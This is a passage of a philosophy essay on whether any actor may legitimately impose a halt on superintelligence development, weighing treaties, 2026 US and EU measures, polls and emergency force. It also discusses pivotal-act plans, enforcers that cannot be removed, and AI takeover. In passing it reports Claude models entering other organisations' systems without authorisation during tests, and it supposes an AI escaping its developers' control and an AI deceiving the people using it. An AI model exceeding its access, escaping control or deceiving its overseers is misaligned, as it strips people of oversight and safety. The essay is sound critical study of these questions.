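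Treaty negotiations also leave most of the talking to officials. A citizens' assembly could add some of the missing public deliberation. Its organisers choose members by lot, as courts choose jurors, and give them time to question experts from every side. Ireland convened one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly made recommendations, parliament debated them, and the question then went to all voters.

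A world assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot would have about 175 members from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Everyone alive would have the same chance of a seat, about one in eight million, but nearly everyone would learn of the decision without having heard the arguments. Such an assembly is better suited to preparing a decision than to making one, and it could not bind any government that had not agreed to follow it.

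### Keeping the decision open to repeal

People who lose a vote, such as the town's opponents of fluoride, have a reason to accept defeat if the decision might later be repealed. Many ordinary laws have some effects that repeal can't undo. If a parliament sets a speed limit too high, for example, some people die. But the community survives, and it can learn from the mistake and lower the limit. Two decisions about AI could end a community's ability to correct its mistakes.

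Two choices about AI could not be reversed by a later vote. One is to build an AI that nobody can control. If people survived, they could vote to switch it off, but the vote would have no effect. The other is to impose a permanent halt through an enforcer too strong for anyone to dismiss. Whoever imposed such a halt could promise to step down if humanity voted for that, but nobody could hold them to the promise. A treaty that calls itself permanent can still be repealed, as long as its members can amend it and the enforcer will comply.

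Governments could avoid depending on such a promise by dividing enforcement among themselves. If each country kept its own inspectors and its own control over chips, the halt would end when enough countries withdrew. This would make the halt easier to repeal but also easier to break. A pessimist who thinks a single defector could kill everyone will not accept much of that risk.

Supporters of a permanent halt may compare it to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Waldron discusses the Ulysses story in *Law and Disagreement* because defenders of bills of rights use it too. He imagines a woman called Bridget who settles on a religious faith, locks up her theological books and tells a friend never to return the key. Later she has serious doubts and asks for it. Unlike Ulysses, who knew that the song would take away his ability to reason,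 Bridget is still reasoning, so her friend would be taking one side in her argument with herself if he kept the key.

A permanent halt might resemble either story. Governments under pressure from a rival may abandon safety even though they know better, as Ulysses would have steered onto the rocks. But in thirty years people might have good evidence that they could build superintelligence safely, and then their wish to lift the halt would be like Bridget's doubts. Since nobody can tell now which case will arise, the halt should have a review date.

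The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970 with a provision that its members meet after 25 years to decide whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, though a member may still withdraw on three months' notice.

A review doesn't settle what happens if the members can't agree. Suppose 100 countries join a halt and any decision needs a two-thirds majority. Then 34 countries can end the halt if it lapses without renewal, or keep it in place indefinitely if it continues until repealed. Under a simple majority the default would matter much less, but pessimists would probably reject that rule, since 51 votes could then restart a race that they expect to kill everyone.

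### The decisions and proposals of 2026

In June 2026 the US government briefly stopped people from using two of the world's most capable AI models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump first delayed an executive order on AI because he feared losing ground to China, then signed a weaker version. That version explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing and called for a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release. Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

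Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody. Officials had asked the company to hold the models back, so they had at least heard its view. Foreign users had no comparable chance to be heard, although they included people defending the computer systems of America's partners, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

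Congress had no part in the decision either. Just Security had argued that the government needed authority from an existing statute or a new law to require licences for AI models. The Harvard Law Review blog considered export-control law a strained basis for the June order. A Biden-era rule would have created the legal category covering a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, but Trump's officials had rescinded that rule in 2025. The R Street Institute complained that the order imposed the licensing the president had just disavowed, with less process than the voluntary framework.

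The order was at least easy to reverse. Commerce partly relaxed it on June 26 and lifted it four days later, and *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. But the same department gave and withdrew the order, so the people who lost access depended on its officials changing their minds.

Waldron's argument allows officials to act quickly. A legislature can decide in advance to let a minister withdraw a dangerous product and have a court review the decision afterwards. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes something similar for AI. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but argues that Congress should require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps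 give itself the power to override such orders.

A further problem is that the government has not published the voluntary framework that followed in August. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. His earlier article for the Center for American Progress gives an example of possible abuse, in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election and refuse the Democrats the same access.

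All five requirements depend on people knowing what the rules are. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar (2022) argues for a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. People cannot argue against a rule they have never seen, or campaign to repeal it, so an unpublished framework fails these requirements even if its contents are sensible.

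In September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Developers monitor their own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

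The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

A company wrongs nobody by promising to audit itself, so the promise does not need a vote. But Waldron would not accept the accord as a substitute for legislation, because the companies and the president made the decision, the public had no representatives whose job was to challenge them, and any signatory could later ignore its promise without breaking a law.

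An alternative failed in the Senate on the same day, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports. Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a bill creating an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report within 72 hours any incident that threatened national security. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the request by objecting, since unanimous consent allows the Senate to pass a bill without a recorded vote only if nobody objects.

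One man's veto was not plainly unfair here, because the bill did not yet have a number and passing it that way would have skipped most of the deliberation on the checklist. Cruz said that Congress should not legislate on AI hastily or in a closed manner, and Waldron's argument supports him on this point. The same argument would support Warner if the bill's opponents then used delay to prevent the Senate from ever voting.

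The European Union has gone further than the United States in putting AI rules through a legislature. In 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, and ministers from the member states approved it too. In 2026 the same institutions amended it, adding a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people, and postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). People who thought the original Act too strict and people who thought it too weak therefore each won something later, as a process for repeal should allow.

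The European procedure also has faults. Malta has six members of the European Parliament for about 560,000 people and Germany has 96 for about 84 million, so a Maltese citizen has about nine times as much representation in the Parliament as a German one. Foreign developers have no vote, but they have to comply only if they want to do business in Europe, whereas the halting actor would leave them no other market.

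The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools to slow AI development. The employees who signed it speak only for themselves, but they are requesting a decision and claim no power over anyone. Better tools for checking what other countries are doing could also help a future treaty, since governments are more likely to accept a common rule if they can see that their rivals are following it.

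In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, objects that Amodei is asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and reports that the proposal was received with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. The company's interest is a good reason for Congress to examine the proposal closely, but it does not make the procedure unfair, because in a democracy anyone may propose a law and elected representatives decide whether to pass it.

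The legislative route also lets the losing side try again. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but could move once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist. If Congress passed Amodei's law, a later Congress could repeal it.

The table compares these measures, apart from the letter, with a treaty to halt AI.

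| Measure | Inclusion | Equal weight | Deliberation | Common decision | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's June order | Officials, after talks with Anthropic | No | Private | One company's models | By the department, or possibly a court |
| White House Accord | Six companies and the president | No | Mostly private | Signatories only | Any signatory can leave |
| EU AI Act and its amendment | EU citizens, through representatives | Roughly | Public debate | The EU market | By the same institutions |
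| Amodei's proposal, if Congress passed it | US citizens, through representatives | Roughly, though the Senate favours small states | Public debate | Frontier developers under US law | By a later Congress |
| A treaty, if parliaments ratified it | Citizens of member democracies | By country, not by person | Mostly between officials | Member countries only | If it allows review or withdrawal |

No measure that governments adopted in 2026 settled whether anybody should build superintelligence, the main question on which pessimists and accelerationists disagree. The EU AI Act regulates how developers make and sell AI. The June order concerned two finished models, and the accord is based on the assumption that the companies will continue. Fair procedures exist within many countries, but no legislature has yet used one to answer this question.

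### Why a poll is not a decision

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

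A halting actor could not fairly claim these figures as a mandate, because respondents did not authorise anyone to do anything. Someone can fear for human survival and still not want one company to close everyone else's laboratories, just as someone can be very worried about crime and still oppose martial law. Respondents also answered separately, without having to hear the other side first, and they knew that no law would follow from their answers. Both polls covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population.

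"Too fast" also leaves open what should happen instead. Suppose a country could halt AI, slow it down or carry on as before. These invented figures show how its voters might rank these options.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Halt | Slow down | Carry on |
| 35% | Slow down | Carry on | Halt |
| 25% | Carry on | Halt | Slow down |

The last group likes open competition but thinks a slowdown would only protect the leading companies, so its members would rather halt everyone than slow down. If a pollster asked whether AI was developing too fast, the other two groups, 75% of voters, would say yes. Yet voters would prefer carrying on to a halt by 60% to 40%. They would also prefer a halt to a slowdown by 65% to 35%, and a slowdown to carrying on by 75% to 25%. Whichever option a government chose, a majority would prefer a different one.

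Condorcet, whose theorem about majorities came up earlier, also discovered this paradox. Unlike a poll, a legislature resolves it, because its members draft a particular bill, amend it and vote for or against it. The order of the votes can change the result, which gives people another reason to disagree about procedure. But the legislature ends up with one law, and voters know which members supported it and can vote them out.

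Polls are still useful evidence about whether representatives are listening to voters. Stanton cites the view that voters used the 2026 midterm elections to show they were unhappy about AI, and says that Democrats seem to be taking this seriously. If Democrats pass a law as a result, it will have an authority that polls lack.

### The same objection to developers

As pessimists point out, developers who keep building AI also impose a contested judgement on everyone. Basu reports that Anthropic warns investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. An investor who reads this can decide not to buy the shares, but a farmer in Kenya faces the same risk without being offered a choice.

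Lazar's account of power in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) helps explain what is wrong with this. On this account, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he otherwise wouldn't. She can do this by affecting how well his life goes, what options he has, or what he believes and wants. A measure of her power should include the risks she exposes him to as well as any actual harm. Power is also more worrying when it covers more of a person's life and when one person holds it over many others. A laboratory that could cause a global catastrophe has extreme power over everyone, even if it never contacts most of them.

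Lazar thinks that power can do good, such as protecting the weak or bringing about social justice. But in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) he holds that those who govern through algorithms must have the authority to govern and follow legitimate procedures, as well as having good aims. These standards raise the question of how AI laboratories could consider themselves democratically authorised. Their founders chose the goal of building very powerful AI, and investors paid for it, but no electorate approved it.

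Developers can reply that they don't need such authority, because they issue no orders and act within existing law. They make a product that people are free not to use, whereas the actor imposing a halt tells other people what to do and threatens them if they refuse.

The first part of this reply isn't quite true of users. Lazar notes that AI models refuse requests their makers disapprove of, such as a request for a picture using a celebrity's face, and that they apply vague terms of service automatically and without appeal. Developers describe this as aligning the models with human values. Lazar thinks that is partly right, but that it is also a way of governing users. Still, a user who dislikes one company's rules can often switch to another, and being subject to such rules is far less serious than being ordered to close a laboratory.

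For everyone else, the reply is correct but incomplete. Laboratories do not claim that bystanders have a duty to obey them, so Raz's question about authority doesn't arise. But people can object to a decision that endangers them even if it doesn't order them to do anything. People who live downstream from a factory, for example, may demand a say in how much it pollutes the river, even though the factory gives them no orders.

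The second part of the reply is stronger. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking their permission, and nobody demands a vote on each journey, because legislatures have already decided who may drive, how fast, and who pays after an accident. An ambulance driver may break the speed limit to save a patient because the law allows it, not because she is sure of her own skill. If legislatures had made comparable decisions about superintelligence, developers who followed them could say that the public had authorised the risk.

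In the United States, Congress has not done this. A defender of the developers could say that not legislating is also a decision, because people in a free society may do whatever the law does not forbid, and voters who want stricter rules can elect different representatives. This is a fair point about most new products, since a legislature can regulate them after seeing what harm they do. It is much less convincing when the first serious accident might kill everybody. A company that lobbied against regulation would also be in a poor position to treat the lack of it as permission.

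The appeal to existing law also assumes that developers can keep their systems within it. Mascellino reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and similar disclosures from Meta and OpenAI. The companies may not have intended this, but if a company can't reliably stop its models from breaking into computers, it can't promise the public that everything it builds will act lawfully.

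Even a perfect American law would authorise developers only on behalf of Americans. A Kenyan farmer cannot vote for Congress, and her parliament cannot inspect a laboratory in California. An American company's decision to build superintelligence therefore also needs some form of international agreement, by the same standard used to reject an order to halt AI development.

This gives the people at risk, and the governments that represent them, a strong claim to decide. It does not permit the halting actor to stop those creating the risk, just as a factory owner's pollution does not entitle a rival to take over the river.

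Governments can still stop developers, which gives developers one real advantage over the halting actor. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models within a day, but no government could do that to an actor with a decisive lead. A developer keeps this advantage only while its systems remain under human control. If it is about to build a system that nobody could switch off, it can no longer defend itself by saying that the public can change the law later.

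## Acting without a fair procedure when the danger is extreme

A laboratory might be months away from finishing an AI system that nobody can control, too soon for governments to negotiate a treaty if that takes years. If the pessimists are right about the danger and no fair procedure can produce a decision in time, people who insist on one could die before the decision is made.

Hershovitz leaves room for this possibility when he concedes that a fair procedure might lose its value if it kept producing disasters. He has in mind a procedure that fails repeatedly, so that people can judge it by its record, whereas extinction would happen once and leave nobody to judge. His reasoning still seems to apply, since a procedure that lets everyone die protects none of the values that made people want it. But the halting actor needs a further argument to show that it may act instead.

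### Using force without claiming authority

The halting actor's best argument is that it does no wrong in stopping laboratories, even if they have no duty to obey it. This liberty to use force is authority only in the weakest sense, and people already grant something like it to private individuals. For example, a passer-by does not need permission to kick in a stranger's door to reach a child in a fire.

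Some philosophers justify the state's use of force in a similar way. They hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls functionalist theories, on which some ends are so urgent that a state may coerce people to achieve them, whether or not they consent. For Christopher Wellman, the end is rescuing people from the dangers of life without a government. Preventing extinction is at least as urgent. Critics such as Simmons and Nozick reply that nobody may violate people's rights just to produce a better result. That is a strong objection to seizing someone's house to build a library, but few people would press it if everyone would otherwise die.

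Even justified force has limits. Taylor, in *Territorial Jurisdiction*, argues that states, like individuals, can lose some of their protection against interference without losing all of it. A state that treats some of its citizens unjustly may lose its right against economic sanctions but keep its right against military occupation. Similarly, a laboratory about to start a dangerous training run might lose its right to finish the run but not its right to use the same chips for weather forecasts. A strike on a data center could also be wrong because it harmed third parties, such as hospitals that depended on the center, even if it did not wrong the laboratory.

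Reasonable disagreement affects how much force a laboratory is liable to. Taylor notes that some philosophers think people are liable to defensive force only if they are to blame for a threat, while others think moral responsibility is enough. A laboratory director might study the evidence and honestly conclude that her system is safe. If she is wrong, she endangers everyone, but she may not be to blame, in which case she keeps her rights under the view that requires blame. The halting actor would then have to justify infringing those rights as a way to save a great many innocent people, which Taylor thinks is sometimes permissible. It might also owe her compensation.

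An actor that relies on this argument gives up any claim to obedience. This hardly matters if the actor only needs to disable one training run, but it matters much more if the halt lasts for years, because the actor will need chip makers to report their sales and engineers to explain what they are building. It can persuade or threaten these people, but ordering them to help doesn't give them a duty to do so.

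An actor that has only a liberty to use force cannot make general rules. It has to show, each time, that the particular project is dangerous enough to justify force. The danger that justified closing a laboratory in March may be absent in November, when the same laboratory wants to train a much smaller system. A legislature can settle such cases in advance by setting a limit that binds everyone.

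Wellman's theory may offer a way to recover a duty to obey. He thinks that people who benefit from a fair collective effort owe their share of it, even if that share makes no noticeable difference. The halting actor could say that every laboratory benefits when the others stop, so each owes the others the same restraint. Against this kind of argument, Nozick imagines neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, and argues that someone who enjoyed the broadcasts without asking for them does not owe a day at the microphone. Functionalists answer that survival, unlike entertainment, is not an optional benefit. This is a good answer if the halt is necessary for survival. Even then, the laboratories would owe restraint to each other rather than to the halting actor, and a skeptic would owe it only if they were wrong about the danger.

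### Governing well after taking over

The philosopher A. John Simmons uses an example to test whether good results can justify a takeover. Anna Stilz describes it in her review of his 2016 book, *Boundaries of Authority*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the example, the United States moves its southern border several miles into Mexico, governs the new territory fairly and gives the residents American citizenship. Most people think these Mexicans have a serious complaint, even though they have the same rights as other Americans. People might have a similar complaint against an actor that imposed a halt on the world, even if the halt was fair and well run.

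One functionalist reply is that people distrust the imaginary conqueror because real annexations nearly always involve violence and injustice, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole reaction. Taylor considers "ideal takeovers", in which a state neither uses nor threatens violence, respects individual rights and then governs justly. He agrees that these still seem unacceptable. On his account, a state becomes liable to interference in proportion to the wrongs it commits or threatens. A reasonably just Mexico that threatened nobody would therefore keep its territory, however well the Americans could govern it.

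Stilz gives a related answer based on Kant. She thinks a state may force people to join it only where this is essential to securing other people's freedom. Americans, for example, don't need to rule a strip of Mexico to be free. But if an anarchist regularly deals with other people and refuses to live under any state, his neighbours need laws and courts to protect their rights against him, so the neighbours may limit his freedom to protect their own.

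A laboratory building superintelligence is more like the anarchist if the pessimists are right, because other people cannot be safe while it continues, and more like the Mexicans if the skeptics are right. Simmons's example therefore rules out defending an emergency halt merely on the ground that it was fair and left people better off, but it doesn't show that a halt would be wrong. Whoever imposes the halt has to show that they couldn't protect people without it. That would not justify much else. Stopping a country's most dangerous training runs might be essential to other people's safety, but deciding how its schools and hospitals may use AI probably would not be.

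### Whose emergency?

Accelerationists, like pessimists, can claim that lives depend on immediate action. An accelerationist who thinks superintelligence would prevent most deaths can call each month of delay an emergency. Bostrom answers the pessimists' slogan that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, by saying that one could equally claim everyone dies if nobody builds it.

The pessimist might reply that a laboratory threatens people, whereas a halt only fails to save them. But a halt also stops others from saving them. If a man held back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowned, bystanders would be allowed to push the man aside, and an accelerationist could claim the same liberty against whoever enforces a halt. The pessimist has to add that this lifeguard's rescue might drown everyone on the beach, which accelerationists and skeptics dispute. Bostrom does not conclude that accelerationists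 may use force against a halt. He says that he examined the interests of people now alive as one part of a more complicated moral view, and that he wouldn't necessarily endorse that standpoint all things considered.

Rival governments would face an emergency too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. A project to build the power to halt all other AI would be an obvious target, and a government that attacked it could claim self-defence. A skeptic who fears the enforcer more than the technology could agree.

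People have a right to defend themselves even though murderers often claim self-defence, so this does not rule out acting in an emergency. But in ordinary emergencies, bystanders can usually see the gun or the fire, and a court can later decide whether the defender's fear was reasonable. If an actor halts AI development, the people whose laboratories it closes may see no danger, and no court could hold the actor accountable to them.

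A rule that lets anyone with a sincere belief act alone would also make mistakes more likely. Suppose ten governments and companies could each use force in an AI emergency, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that one has begun. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is about 40%, so the rule would be dangerous even if all ten were careful.

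Some emergencies would be much easier to recognise. Barnett and Scher give the example of an AI that copies itself out of its developers' control and tries to gain power. Skeptics could see this happening and would want someone to stop it. They might accept emergency force against an AI that had already escaped, but not against a laboratory that might build such an AI next year. Pessimists will say that there would be no such warning from a sufficiently capable AI, or that it would come when nobody could respond. If so, others would most readily accept the exception when it may be too late for emergency force to work.

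### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to the plan before anyone carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepts that AI able to do whatever people can might cause human extinction, and that if one group built it safely and the world let others continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe version. But he denies that the first group should therefore use its AI to shut the others down. By then he had heard the argument for doing so from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious.

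Much of his criticism concerns what the plan would do to the organisation that adopted it. To carry it out, a laboratory would have to hire people willing to sabotage its competitors, and other institutions would stop trusting it. As the staff grew, they would suspect each other of disloyalty. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before a rival could stop them or defend itself. Competitors would hear about the plan from former employees, fear an attack and take more risks to get ahead, so the plan would make the race more dangerous even if nobody carried it out.

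Critch also thinks the argument leaves out an alternative. Before a company can overpower everyone, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. He agrees that humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI developers to build that capability. An AI that carried out the attack might also be deceiving the people who used it.

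Critch originally wrote that such evidence could support "legitimate" global regulation. A commenter complained that people use this word to blur several different claims. Someone who calls a medical test illegitimate might mean that it doesn't work, that it has side effects or that the regulator hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and changed his wording to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors". His case is mostly about consequences, so it can persuade a pessimist who doesn't care about fair procedures, but it has less force when the consequences are different. For example, Barnett and Scher mention that a government project that never planned to stop anyone could find itself far ahead and quickly switch to enforcing a halt. Most of the damage that Critch expects from years of hostile intentions would then not have occurred.

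Another commenter replied that people who favour a pivotal act have less hope of persuading governments. On this view, saying that the United Nations should handle the problem is no use if nobody can get the UN to care. This argument seemed more compelling in 2022 than it does now, because the US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can act quickly when it wants to.

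In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many states and companies should make the world safe together, for example by making the internet far more secure and installing devices that could disable any computer running an AI that had escaped human control. Each would do part of the work in its own territory, so nobody would have to change the whole world at once. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talks about burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI, to be frank about how frightening any effective plan would be.

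Yudkowsky is right that a distributed plan would need force too, and Critch does not explain how it would handle a country that refused. But it also matters who controls the force. If twenty governments had to agree before anyone used the devices, no single leader could use them out of panic or ambition, though a single government might be able to block a necessary response.

MIRI's Rob Bensinger made this worry more precise by distinguishing a project that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. American regulators who blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but he thinks many more people suffered for lack of testing. Extra committees could likewise slow down the most careful AI project until a careless one overtook it. He also thought people should discuss pivotal acts openly, because a group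 that had never thought about one might rush into it at the last minute. This is a good reason to study emergency plans, but it gives no reason to let the group that would carry one out decide when the emergency has begun.

### A halt that hands the decision back

A more modest actor would stop the race only until a fair procedure could decide what should happen next. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, defends a version of this idea in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of advanced AI, but since none exists, he thinks a small group will probably have to prevent the catastrophe. He holds that this group must not decide the long-term future, because that could be like ancient Rome fixing its morals for ever. It should make the world safe from AI and then pass the larger decisions to a healthy process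 that lets people's values develop.

Soares is optimistic that such a group would keep its word. He argues that people competent and sane enough to solve the technical problem would probably also see why they should give up their power, and that the serious researchers he knows already want to. This may be true of those researchers, but the people who end up controlling the system could be their employers, their government or whoever replaces them. A skeptic needs assurances about why the halt is necessary, how long it will last and how the actor will return its power, and she needs to be able to check them without relying on anyone's good character.

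The actor must show **necessity**, meaning that no fairer method would work in time. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, replied to Soares' essay that he thought it too early to give up on international agreement. The main ideas behind nuclear deterrence dated from around 1960, and the superpowers signed an arms-control agreement in 1972. In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and states signed it four years later. The New START nuclear treaty took about two years. Bensinger feared that most plans for governing AI needed something like fifty years, and that the world might have only five or even one.

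Belfield's examples show that fifty years is too pessimistic, but they don't show that governments could agree on a worldwide halt in one year. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. An actor with a few months' warning might therefore meet the necessity condition. An actor that had seen the danger coming for five years and spent that time building its own lead would have a much weaker case, because it would have helped create the emergency it used as an excuse.

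Governments can also make the exception less necessary by preparing for it. Barnett and Scher want them to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, to halt dangerous AI everywhere. They contrast this with a halt imposed by an American project that had gained a decisive advantage, which they call "very unilateral". The US government is on their list, but it would also be unilateral if it acted alone. A coalition that had agreed on the switch beforehand could act within days without having appointed itself.

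If an actor's excuse for acting alone is that a fair procedure would take too long, the excuse lasts only until the procedure has had enough time. Going by Belfield's examples, that might be two to five years. The actor could not use the same excuse to enforce the halt of several decades that Barnett and Scher think might be necessary, so the procedure would have to choose it.

A fixed date has the disadvantage that researchers may learn a great deal before it arrives. Bostrom models a developer who runs a new safety test each time research has reduced the risk by another 20%. A system that has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 60% of the time. The best plan in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results decide. Otherwise, a pessimist could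 always ask for one more test, and an accelerationist could accept the first pass. The halt should therefore end on a fixed date unless someone other than the halting actor reviews the evidence and renews the halt.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, say that a halt's designers must consider how to reverse it once AI is safe, as well as how to preserve AI's benefits and win political support. A technically reversible halt does not guarantee the return of power, because an actor who can lift the halt may choose not to.

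The chance that it never ends makes a large difference. Take the short halt from the worked example, which removes half the risk at a cost of 2 points out of 100. If the halt became permanent, it would remove all the risk but cost 97 points. Let *s* be the chance that this happens and *p* the chance of catastrophe without a halt. Ignoring every other harm that the actor might do, the halt does more good than harm if

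$$(1-s)(50p-2)+s(100p-97)>0$$

| Chance that the halt never ends (*s*) | Chance of catastrophe needed to justify it (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 35% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% should therefore support the halt only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 9%. These figures count only people now alive.

To lower *s*, the actor would have to start giving up power during the halt. It could invite inspectors from rival countries into its laboratories, close its own dangerous projects first, and share control of the enforcement system with governments that disagree with it. A pessimist who fears defectors will want to postpone these steps, but the longer she postpones them, the less reason others have to believe that the halt will end.

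The hardest case is when the procedure reaches what the actor considers the wrong answer, for example if the governments vote to resume development after three years of debate. The actor must then either give way and risk the catastrophe it acted to prevent, or refuse, in which case it never handed the decision over. Someone who is 95% sure of disaster will be strongly tempted to refuse. To have the better justification that a temporary halt offers, an actor therefore has to accept before it begins that the decision may go against it.

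A skeptic who puts the danger at 0.12% would still oppose this halt on its merits, since even the most favourable row of the table requires a 4% chance of catastrophe to justify it. But she might accept a general rule for emergencies if she could agree to it in advance. The Roman republic had such a rule, which let a consul appoint a dictator in a crisis, normally for no more than six months. It worked for centuries, although Sulla and later Caesar held the office without that limit. A modern version could let a group of governments freeze AI development for six months if an AI had escaped human control and independent experts had confirmed it. The skeptic could accept this because she thinks it will probably never happen, and because the same rule would restrain a company that tried to declare an emergency by itself. A pessimist might think the trigger comes far too late, but the two could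 bargain over it beforehand, which they could not do with an actor that had already taken control.

### Whether irreversible loss gives pessimists a special claim

A pessimist may answer that people can apologise for an unnecessary halt, but extinction would leave no one to apologise. Extinction would also end any chance of repealing a policy, so someone who values fair procedures has a reason to prevent it beyond the lives at stake.

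Deaths during a halt are also irreversible, but they do not end the procedure. Although this won't console a dying patient, it gives the pessimist an argument that the accelerationist cannot simply copy.

The same argument counts against an enforcer that nobody can remove, and it can also count against waiting. Bostrom argues that humanity faces other threats to its survival, which seem likely to grow as new technologies appear, and that superintelligence could reduce them. If those threats carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, a fifty-year halt would expose people to an almost 5% chance of extinction, though a short halt would add very little risk.

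The claim also depends on how likely the irreversible loss is. Almost any new technology has some tiny chance of ending civilisation, so a rule that let people use force whenever such a chance existed would permit force against almost any new technology.

If a developer wants to demolish a historic building and its neighbours sue to save it, a judge can order the developer to wait, because a verdict after the demolition would be useless. The judge doesn't have to be sure that the neighbours will win, but the neighbours usually need to show that they have a serious case and would suffer harm that money couldn't repair. They may also have to promise to compensate the developer for the delay if they lose. Because AI could cause irreversible loss, pessimists have a good claim to a similar order against the most dangerous projects. But the neighbours have to ask a judge for the order, and may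 not stop the demolition by force on their own authority.
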